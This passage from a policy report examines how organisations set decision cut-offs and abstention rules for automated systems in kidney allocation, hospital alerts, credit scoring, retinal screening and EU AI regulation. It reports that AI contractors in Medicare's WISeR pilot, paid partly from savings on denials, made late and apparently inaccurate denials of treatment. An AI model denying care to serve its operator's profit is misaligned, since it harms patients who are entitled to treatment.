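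On 21,574 kidneys held out for testing, the two models agreed on 79.4%, only one made a recommendation for 14.2%, and the system deferred on the remaining 6.5%. The system's average penalty per kidney was 0.143. Keeping every kidney in sequence would have given an average penalty of 0.345, because 34.5% of them were not accepted within 100 offers.

The kidneys on which the system deferred were not the hardest. Where only one model made a recommendation, the system was right 57% or 61% of the time, depending on the model. Pollack and colleagues used a more complex model for the deferred kidneys, and it was right 70% of the time. An interval can be narrow because the model was trained on many similar kidneys, even if their outcomes were almost evenly split. An organisation that wants deferral to cover the most difficult cases would need to add another rule.

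The system would have flagged 1,920 (70.1%) of 2,738 discarded kidneys in the better range of donor quality. Pollack and colleagues estimate that about 3,700 of the kidneys that went unused in 2023 could have been flagged. A flagged kidney might still not be transplanted. The system predicts whether somebody will accept a kidney, but it doesn't predict how well the kidney will work or determine who should receive it. No people decided the deferred cases in the study, so it doesn't show whether people would do better than the complex model.

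The choice of β affects individual patients. A rule in one model gives an interval of 49.9% to 66.3%, just below the cut-off, so the system moves the kidneys it covers out of sequence when the other model abstains. If β were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the cut-off would be 62.5%, inside the interval, and a person would have to decide. Pollack and colleagues chose 0.5 themselves and leave it to later studies to ask clinicians and procurement staff what β should be.

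An AI agent also compared the 113 rules behind the system's decisions with medical literature to check whether past practice was worth copying. It suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned donors with sudden kidney damage. Doctors have often declined these donors' kidneys, although recent studies suggest that many work well. A cut-off set by carefully weighing the consequences of errors can still repeat an old mistake if the probabilities come from old decisions.

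### What hospitals learn about the software they buy

A hospital needs to know how the software performs to choose a sensible cut-off. In the United States, some of that information could come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes certain decision support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains which software the agency considers excluded. To be excluded, software must broadly support a health professional, not analyse images or signals, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely mainly on them. The exclusion doesn't cover the hospital's chatbot, because patients and their families use it.

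In its 2022 guidance, the FDA generally expected clinical decision support software to offer a list of options. The 2026 guidance allows a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. This makes sense, because padding the list with bad options wouldn't help a doctor. However, software that shows one recommendation has already applied somebody's cut-off, and the doctor can't apply a different cut-off unless the software also displays the probability. Software outside device regulation also isn't subject to any error limits the FDA might attach to approval.

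The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another federal agency, certifies the record software that hospitals need to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, ONC required certified software with a predictive tool to give its users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would monitor it. The requirement applied to any tool that learns from example data, under the definition in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), so it covered sepsis alerts.

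ONC finalised the removal of the source attributes on 26 October 2026, in a rule known as HTI-5. It also dropped the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC had set out its reasons in the proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register (2025):

- Developers reported that most clinicians had neither the time nor the technical background to use the attributes, and ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one.
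- ONC had once estimated that better choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, and now believed that such benefits were not appearing.
- The requirement applied to makers of certified record software but not to other companies selling similar AI.
- Developers found it costly and said that it held back innovation, and a presidential order of January 2025 called for the removal of barriers to American AI.

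The argument from missing evidence is weak because hospitals had had the attributes for less than a year when ONC published the proposal, and nobody had to publish how often staff opened them. A saving spread over ten years would also be hard to detect in the first year. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but extending the requirement to other companies would address it equally well, although ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to do so.

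Most commenters opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that the attributes were mainly useful to the committees that buy software and check its safety, not to clinicians during a shift. This objection seems right, since those committees also choose the cut-offs and can't estimate net benefit without a validation study. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. WEDI, a health technology industry group, also opposed the changes to decision support, according to TechTarget. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a warning that HTI-5 would end the only federal transparency requirement for clinical AI in certified records, which more than 96% of American hospitals use.

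ONC gave way on other points, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria after proposing to remove 34. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC estimated the whole rule would save $1.55 billion. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. Nonalgorithmic gives the December date for the source attributes, so developers have to supply them until then.

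After that, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it in the contract. A chain of 50 hospitals can make disclosure a condition of purchase, but a hospital with 25 beds will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

### Small hospitals

Many hospitals don't measure what their software does, though the case for letting them choose risk thresholds assumes that they can. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have run these checks.

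Hiring a statistician would not fully solve the problem, because a small hospital has too few cases to measure an alert's performance precisely. Suppose a hospital has 500 stays a year, 35 of them with sepsis, and its alert catches 12 of the 35, or 34%. The 95% confidence interval for the share it catches runs from about 21% to 51%, so after a year the hospital can't tell whether the alert catches a fifth of cases or half. It would need to combine its results with those of similar hospitals, and a supplier, a regional network or a regulator is better placed to organise that.

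*HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that when the US health department invited comments on AI, hospitals and others in the sector asked for support with evaluating and governing these tools. The National Rural Health Association (NRHA) said in its comments on HTI-5 that it had supported the earlier rule partly because the rule made algorithms more transparent.

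A small hospital may do best to adopt a cut-off tested elsewhere on similar patients and adjust it for its own staffing. Even without a statistician, it could still count its alerts and how often staff ignore them.

### Cost pressure

A hospital that counts only its own expenses tends to set the cut-off for an alert too high, because it pays for the nurse who answers a false alarm while the patient bears most of the harm from a missed case. Lawsuits and quality ratings give the hospital a reason to set the cut-off lower.

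Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot called WISeR in which AI companies in six states help decide whether it will pay for certain treatments. Part of the companies' income comes from the money that denials save, so they have a financial interest in denying treatment. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that officials sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months. Nonalgorithmic reports that the problems included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

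In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised this to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. A system that approves only clear cases and refers the rest to a person, like the kidney system, would produce the same pattern even if it worked perfectly, so these figures don't prove that the companies had set the cut-off to favor denial. But patients whose requests went to a reviewer had to wait, and a company that earns money from denials has little reason to reduce the number of requests sent to reviewers.

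Publishing the cut-off and the costs behind it would make this kind of pressure easier to see. Officials recorded WISeR's problems but did not announce them, and the public learned of them only because of a lawsuit.

### Patients who are never asked

Pauker and Kassirer's B and H are benefits and harms to the patient, but the people who assign their values usually work for the hospital. This may matter little for sepsis, since few patients would object to an unnecessary visit from a doctor, and someone confused by fever can't state a preference.

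Who sets the threshold matters more when patients would disagree about it. American transplant rules require a patient's written consent before anyone offers them a kidney in the bottom 15% for expected quality. No such rule requires anyone to ask people on the waiting list about β, the setting that determines how readily the system passes them over. At β = 0.5, the most accurate model that Pollack and colleagues tested would have moved 1,870 of 13,612 easily placed kidneys of better quality out of sequence, each time passing over people near the top of the list for no gain. People who have waited longest might want a higher β, and those far down the list might want a lower one.

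A waiting list needs one rule for everybody, so asking each patient to choose β would not help. The procurement organisation could put patients on the committee that chooses β and publish the value with the reasons for it. Earlier research found socioeconomic differences among the recipients of kidneys offered out of sequence, so the committee would also need to know who gains and who loses under each value.

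### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that divides the decision among several parties. An AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system may choose only from a short list of skin treatments (*Becker's Hospital Review*, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a sample every week.

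The state limits the harm by restricting the list of drugs, the company decides how its system chooses among them, and physicians catch errors in the early stages. Nobody has to agree on a confidence threshold in advance. The arrangement also produces local evidence before the checks loosen. Few hospitals had such evidence when they switched on a sepsis alert.

The stages are short, however. If 1% of the system's prescriptions were harmful, there would be a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that the first 100 contained none. Even 500 prescriptions without a harmful one would be consistent with a harm rate of about 0.6%, or one in 170. That is probably good enough for a cream that might irritate the skin. For a blood thinner, that rate would be far too high, and a pilot would need thousands of reviewed cases before physicians stopped approving each prescription.

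## People judged by a threshold they did not choose: credit scoring

A lender and a loan applicant may want different results, whereas a hospital and its patients mostly want the same one, even where they would weigh the risks differently. The lender sets its cut-off to suit its profits, and an applicant who falls short may hear of it only in a refusal letter. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, so credit has a long record of what people can learn about a threshold someone else applied to them.

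### How profit and loss fix the cut-off

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to repay. From its past loans, a lender works out what share of borrowers at each score defaulted (stopped repaying). It treats that share as the probability p that a new applicant with the same score will default. If a repaid loan earns a profit of G and a default causes a loss of L, lending has an expected profit of (1 − p)G − pL. This is above zero when

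p < G/(G + L)

Suppose a repaid loan earns $600 and a default costs $5,400. One default then cancels the profit on nine good loans, so the cut-off is a 10% chance of default (600/6,000). The table uses these figures for 1,000 applicants.

| Score | Applicants | Default rate | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 and above | 200 | 2% | $480 |
| 680–739 | 200 | 5% | $300 |
| 640–679 | 200 | 9% | $60 |
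| 600–639 | 200 | 14% | −$240 |
| Below 600 | 200 | 25% | −$900 |

The lender makes the most money by approving everyone who scores 640 or more. It then approves 600 people, of whom 32 default, and refuses 400, of whom 322 would have repaid. The lender still does better by refusing all 400, because the other 78 would have defaulted and cost it $421,200, while the 322 good loans would have earned only $193,200.

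The cut-off also moves when the applicants have not changed. If the lender's borrowing costs rise and the profit on a good loan falls to $400, the cut-off drops to 6.9%, and the lender starts refusing people who score between 640 and 679.

The formula leaves out the applicant's gains and losses. Suppose a borrower who repays gains $900 from having the loan, and one who defaults loses $2,000 through fees and damaged credit. Adding these to the lender's figures raises the cut-off to 1,500/8,900, or about 17%, and people who score between 600 and 639 would get loans. If default instead costs the borrower $12,000, perhaps because it leads to eviction, the cut-off falls to about 8%, which is stricter than the lender's own. A lender that counts only its profits can therefore be too strict or too lenient from the applicants' point of view.

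Many lenders also send some applications to an underwriter, an employee who examines them individually. Suppose a review costs $40, catches 60% of the people who would default, and wrongly turns away 10% of those who would repay. Its expected profit is 540(1 − p) − 2,160p − 40, which simplifies to 500 − 2,700p. A review is more profitable than automatic approval when p is above about 3%, and more profitable than automatic refusal when p is below about 18.5%. The lender should approve the top group, refuse the bottom one and review the three in between. If it has too few underwriters to review all three, it should review the applicants closest to 10%, where a review adds the most profit.

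### Manual review and abstention

Manual review resembles a chatbot's abstention, since in both cases the system leaves people to deal with the cases that it would handle badly alone. Refusing credit is different because the applicant can't supply the money herself, whereas the daughter can still phone a pharmacist and act on the advice when the hospital's chatbot answers "I don't know".

A credit cut-off, like the one for sepsis, is a decision cut-off rather than a confidence threshold. At a default risk of 14%, the lender refuses even though the applicant will probably repay. At a risk of 50%, the outcome is most uncertain, but the lender refuses automatically because a loan that risky isn't worth reviewing.

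A single probability also doesn't show how much the lender knows. One applicant may have a ten-year record that puts the risk between 13% and 15%. Another, who has just moved to the country, may have almost no record, so the risk could be anywhere from 4% to 30%. Both appear in the lender's system as 14%. The kidney allocation system would have decided the first case and deferred on the second, because the wider range includes the cut-off. A lender that applied the same rule would send newcomers to an underwriter instead of counting missing information against them.

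Errors are also harder to count in credit. A developer can check the answers a chatbot withheld against the correct ones, but a lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can estimate this from similar borrowers, or lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Lending to 100 people from the 600–639 group would cost about $24,000 on average. If 14 of them defaulted, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 22%, so the lender couldn't be sure that the group's default rate was above its 10% limit. At the same default rate, a sample of 1,000 would narrow the interval to about 12% to 16%, but would cost about $240,000.

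### What an American letter of refusal contains

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements it through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so it is not enough to say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" or that the refusal was based on the lender's internal policies.

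Under the CFPB's official commentary, the lender must name the factors it actually scored, even one as puzzling as "age of automobile", but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the score fell in a "gray band" and an underwriter then refused the loan, the lender must give reasons from both the score and the underwriter's assessment.

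A lender can choose the reasons it gives for denying credit in more than one way. It may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the minimum, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same applicant.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
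|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 40 | 48 | 75 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Time in current job | 70 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 190 | 202 | 240 |

When the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, her biggest shortfall is the length of her credit history, which only time can fix. But when it compares her with all applicants, her biggest shortfall is how much of her credit limit she is using, which she might fix within a month by paying off a card. The lender could lawfully give either reason in its denial letter, and it would not have to tell her that she was ten points short.

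When a lender relies on a report from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to give the applicant the credit score it used and some related information. According to the Federal Reserve, that information includes the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the applicant's score, normally no more than four. Disclosing those factors does not satisfy Regulation B, because the factors that lowered the bureau's score may not be the lender's reasons for refusing.

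None of these provisions requires the lender to disclose its cut-off. The CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022), a model letter for lenders to adapt, tells applicants that they did not score enough points for approval. It has blanks for their credit score and for the lowest and highest possible scores, but not for the score they needed. An applicant with 655 on a scale from 300 to 850 can't tell whether the lender required 660 or 780.

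Lenders come closest to having a duty to record the cut-off when they mail offers to people who haven't applied. Under the U.S. Code, a lender that picks recipients from credit files must keep its selection criteria on file for three years. It must tell recipients that they met the criteria, but it doesn't have to say what the criteria were.

### The withdrawn circulars and the new Regulation B

The CFPB once gave lenders more detailed advice on how these duties apply to AI. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for it to understand. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender may not simply tick the closest reason on a sample form. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. A lender that cut a customer's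 credit limit because of where they shopped would need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 69 guidance documents withdrawn, but the laws, regulations and official interpretations stayed the same (National Consumer Law Center, 2025). A lender must therefore still give accurate and specific reasons, whatever model it uses. But the agency's examples of reasons that are too vague are no longer current guidance for lenders, and an applicant who complains about "insufficient projected income" can't cite them as such.

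The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a final rule on discrimination of 22 April 2026, which amended Regulation B but did not change the duty to give reasons. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still contains the same advice on choosing and describing reasons.

The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not make lenders liable for unintended discriminatory effects (disparate impact). Suppose most applicants who score between 640 and 679 belong to one ethnic group, and a lender raises its cut-off to 680 without a business reason. Under the old rule, the lender could be liable even if it had not intended to discriminate. Applicants who suspect that a cut-off is unfair have therefore lost one way to challenge it, and they still have no right to know what it is.

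Greenberg Traurig warns in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may disagree with the agency. The National Urban League and an association of community developers, represented by the National Consumer Law Center, sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to the Center's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

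In a separate rule of 1 May, the CFPB removed prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders collect on small business loans. Both would have helped outsiders compare the effects of different lenders' cut-offs.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. Credit bureaus argued that they make no such decisions, because banks decide whom to lend to.

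The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit bureau involved. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA. When she asked the bureau for an explanation, it gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

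According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that where a lender relies so heavily on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the bureau could avoid explaining the score by saying it had decided nothing, and the bank usually couldn't explain it properly because it wouldn't know how the bureau had calculated it.

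American law takes nearly the opposite position. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them that the bureau did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it.

The judgment depends heavily on how banks use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the judges relied on the referring court's description of this use. If underwriters at another bank regularly approve people with low scores, the bureau could argue that its score does not determine the outcome there. The ruling also leaves a smaller gap, because a bureau can explain why someone has a score of 655 but may not know that the bank set its minimum at 660.

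When the score is treated as a decision, the scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Applicants must also be able to give their point of view, challenge the result and have a human intervene.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on how much a company has to explain about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. Yet the information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

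An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose the data it had used about CK, the formula, the points she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same points. The expert thought it should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information. Even these disclosures would not have included the minimum score for a phone contract.

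The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A complicated formula alone is not enough, because few people could understand it. The judges suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. This could be more useful to an applicant than the formula, because a lender that says "You would have been approved if your card balance had been €400 lower" shows her what she could change. Calculating the €400 requires knowing the cut-off.

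The company had also relied on trade secrecy. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"* explains that a company claiming secrecy may have to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. An Austrian law generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the judgment makes that law incompatible with EU law.

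### Human review under the Consumer Credit Directive

Both judgments concern decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank could try to avoid them by having an employee approve each refusal. Directive (EU) 2023/2225, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, makes this harder. Member states had to apply national rules implementing it from 20 November 2026, and those rules cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000 other than mortgages.

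Under Article 18 of the directive, applicants have rights whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. They can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks and how it affected the decision. They can also give their point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay and, where it used automated processing, inform them of these rights. (The EU AI Act separately classifies most credit scoring as high-risk and has its own right to explanation.)

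The directive also requires that a lender grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, but it sets no percentage for "likely". In the table, even people who score below 600 have a 75% chance of repaying. Many people would call that likely, but a lender would lose $900 on each of them.

How much a review helps depends on what the reviewer may change. A reviewer who can only check the data and reapply the same cut-off will correct a wrong address or a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The newcomer with a thin credit file needs a reviewer who can consider other evidence, such as years of rent payments. The directive probably wouldn't help CK, because an ordinary phone contract paid monthly isn't a credit agreement.

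### Should lenders publish their cut-offs?

An applicant who knows the cut-off can decide what to do next. The woman who scored 190 might pay off her card and reapply, while someone who scored 90 would know to look elsewhere. Publishing the cut-off before people apply would also spare them hopeless applications, which can hurt later ones. Each application can add a recent enquiry, and the CFPB's model letter lists the number of recent enquiries as a sample reason for refusal.

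Few applicants could use an error rate, such as the fact that 322 of 400 refused people would have repaid, but a regulator or journalist could use it to ask whether the lender had set its cut-off sensibly. Without such figures, nobody holds the lender accountable for refusing people who would have repaid, although its shareholders hold it accountable for bad loans.

Lenders could object that people would game a published cut-off. Some ways of raising a score, such as paying bills on time, make a person a better risk, but others only change the score. In the 2000s, Americans with poor credit paid strangers to add them to well-managed credit card accounts, until the scoring company FICO revised its formula to limit the effect.

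Honest applicants may be refused credit because others game their scores. Suppose 50 people with a 14% risk of default raise their scores from the group just below 640 to the group just above it. That group then has 250 people and 25 expected defaults, a rate of 10%, so the lender no longer makes a profit on it. If more people do the same, the lender will raise its cut-off and refuse the 200 people who were already in the group.

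In a Kenyan experiment reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight paid people according to how an algorithm classified their smartphone use. People changed their behaviour when they learned the rule. An algorithm designed to allow for this did better than a standard one when people knew the rules. The experiment supports keeping some weights secret, but it is much weaker evidence against publishing a cut-off. Someone who knows only that they need a score of 640 doesn't know how to reach it, and American lenders already have to disclose the factors that lowered a score.

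Lenders may also respond to a public cut-off. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from American lenders, advised particular caution with credit scores below 620. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Keys and colleagues found that some loans just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below it, although borrowers with higher scores should have been slightly less likely to default. They concluded that lenders had checked borrowers above 620 less carefully because those loans were easier to sell. Bubb and Kaufman later disputed the role of loan sales, but they also attributed the jump to more careful checks below 620. A lender that publishes a cut-off should keep checking the people who pass it.

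The trade secret objection is stronger for the formula than for the cut-off, because a rival with the formula could copy years of work. Knowing the cut-off could help a rival advertise to people who narrowly missed it, which would hurt the lender but might benefit those applicants. Some cut-offs are already public. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for many first-time buyers, has long published a minimum score of 580 for its smallest down payment. A commercial lender that changes its cut-off every few months could compromise by telling each refused applicant the cut-off that applied to them and publishing the full history a year later.

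A cut-off may also be useless on its own. A lender may refuse someone with a high score because of a recent bankruptcy, and an applicant who is 40 points short may not know how to gain them. This is a good reason to give applicants the cut-off together with the change that would have led to approval. The lender has to accept that change in practice, because an applicant who pays off a card and is refused again has lost money by following the explanation.

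### Whether people act on what they learn

The clearest evidence on behaviour concerns credit scores rather than letters of refusal. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. A lender emailed a randomly chosen group to say they could view their score online. This group became slightly less likely to fall behind on payments than borrowers who received no such emails, and their average score rose slightly. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their own score.

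These effects were small, partly because many people who received the emails never looked at their score. A refused applicant has a stronger reason to pay attention. But the borrowers in the experiment could check their score again every few months, while a refusal letter arrives once, often when the person needs money urgently and has little chance to improve their finances before borrowing.

A letter can also prompt someone to find a mistake. In a study published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people check their credit reports. About one in five participants got credit bureaus to correct their reports by disputing errors, and about one in twenty moved into a better risk category. But researchers had helped them go through their reports line by line, so someone with only a letter would probably find fewer errors. She would have more reason to look if the letter showed that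 she had missed the cut-off by ten points.

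## Limits set by regulators and courts: the EU AI Act and liability

A refused loan applicant and the father on the blood thinner are both subject to a threshold that an organisation chose and that they can't negotiate, which is a common reason for a regulator to step in. The regulator could set the limit itself, for example by ruling that at most 5% of a hospital chatbot's answers about medicines may be wrong. It could instead require the hospital to choose a limit and defend it to an inspector, or require it only to publish its error rate.

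These powers require different knowledge. To set a good number, the regulator has to know how much errors and unanswered questions harm patients, while an inspector only has to judge the hospital's reasoning. A disclosure rule works only if readers understand the number and can act on it.

### A minimum agreed in advance: IDx-DR

In 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. It analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness, and reports whether a patient has more than a mild case, without a doctor checking the result. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

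*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. The manufacturer paid for the trial and designed it with input from the FDA. Staff at ten American clinics tested 900 people with diabetes, using a version of the system with a fixed cut-off. To succeed, the system needed a sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) above 75% and a specificity (the share of people without it whom it clears) above 77.5%. The targets were higher, at 85% and 82.5%.

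The system reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial gave good evidence that sensitivity exceeded the 75% minimum, but not that it exceeded the 85% target.

A minimum of 75% lets a system miss up to one case in four, but a stricter minimum might have kept out a system that was better than the care it replaced. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend, and in earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining patients by eye had found only 33% to 73% of cases.

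Abràmoff and colleagues also counted abstentions. Of 852 patients with a reliable reference diagnosis, 33 (4%) got no result, and ten of those had the disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83%. If their clinics refer all ten to a specialist, as they should, it rises to 88%.

The numerical minimum applied only to that trial. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* created a class for similar devices. Their manufacturers must measure accuracy and describe the patients and clinics in their tests, but the rule for the class sets no minimum sensitivity. A second system, EyeArt, gained clearance in 2020, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026).

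### The same system without eye drops

Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes hospital. The staff used no drops to widen patients' pupils, whereas about a quarter of patients in the American trial had needed them before the system could give a result.

| | American trial | German hospital |
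|---|---|---|
| Patients with no result | 4% | 33% |
| Sensitivity among patients with a result | 87% | 90% |
| Sensitivity if no result counts as a miss | 83% | 53% |

The German figure of 33% includes 8% for whom staff couldn't take a full set of photographs. Among the patients it answered, the system detected a slightly larger share of cases in Germany than in the trial, but its specificity was 83%, down from 91%. Both measures were above the FDA's minimums. But the system answered far fewer people, and the published figures imply that 42% of patients with more than mild disease got no result, compared with 31% of the others. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, studied some of the same hospital's patients and found that those with unusable photographs were also older, with an average age of 61, compared with 46 for those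 with a result.

A hospital can make this safe by sending everyone without a result to an ophthalmologist. Of the 900 patients IDx-DR would have sent to one, 571 would have gone because they had no result. The system would still have nearly halved the ophthalmologists' examinations, but a hospital that expected only 4% of patients to have no result, as in the trial, would have been badly short of appointments.

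Other clinics have had results between these two. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* reports that IDx-DR gave no result for 209 of 1,350 patients (15%). A system can also abstain too rarely. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), the software accepted every photograph, although human checkers judged 68 of them (18.6%) too poor to grade. Two of the five cases it missed were among those 68.

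A regulator who sets error limits also needs to set the coverage and the conditions of use. Otherwise a manufacturer can meet the limits by answering only the easy cases, or a clinic can cause the same result by leaving out the eye drops.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators have used numerical limits for decades. Under European and American guidance for large aircraft, a failure that would cause a crash is acceptable only if it is likely to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, or 114,000 years of continuous flying. Regulators derived this figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to occur about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed about 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft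 and divided the allowance equally among them.

For software, however, the regulators prescribe how carefully developers must specify, check and test it, with stricter requirements where a failure would be worse. They don't ask for a failure rate, because no practical amount of testing could demonstrate one that low. A chatbot's errors are common enough to count, so a regulator could check a 5% limit with a few thousand questions. Choosing questions like those that patients will ask is harder.

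In 1986, the American nuclear regulator set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that no member of the public should face a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year from a large industrial plant. It regarded a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

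The British approach would suit a hospital chatbot quite well. A regulator could forbid an error rate above 10% for answers about medicines, ignore rates below 1%, and require the hospital to justify anything in between. The two families who asked about ibuprofen needed thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7. A regulator can't tell them apart, but this approach would leave the hospital some room to do so. The method would still need an allowance for unanswered questions because, unlike shutting down a nuclear plant, failing to answer may leave someone in pain.

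Fixed numbers work best for a system like IDx-DR, which looks for one disease in one kind of image and leads to one action, a referral. A regulator can then compare it with existing care. Like an accountable hospital, a regulator can also be too cautious, because the public rarely notices the people a rejected product would have helped.

### What the AI Act asks, article by article

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers uses as different as exam marking and robot surgery, so a single error limit would make little sense. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, an example given in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. They also include AI in products that need outside safety checks under the laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices.

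| Article | Who must act | Duty | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Reduce risks until those remaining are "judged to be acceptable"; test against probability thresholds defined beforehand | What is acceptable, and which thresholds to use |
| 13 | Provider | Tell deployers what accuracy to expect, on what measure, and what could change it | Whether to report coverage |
| 14 | Provider and deployer | Enable staff to override the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much | How often staff should disagree with it |
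| 15 | Provider | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions | The level |
| 25 | Whoever changes the system | Take over the provider's duties after a substantial modification | Whether a new threshold is one |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent staff, monitor the system, and tell people when an Annex III system helps decide about them | Whether to tell them the threshold |
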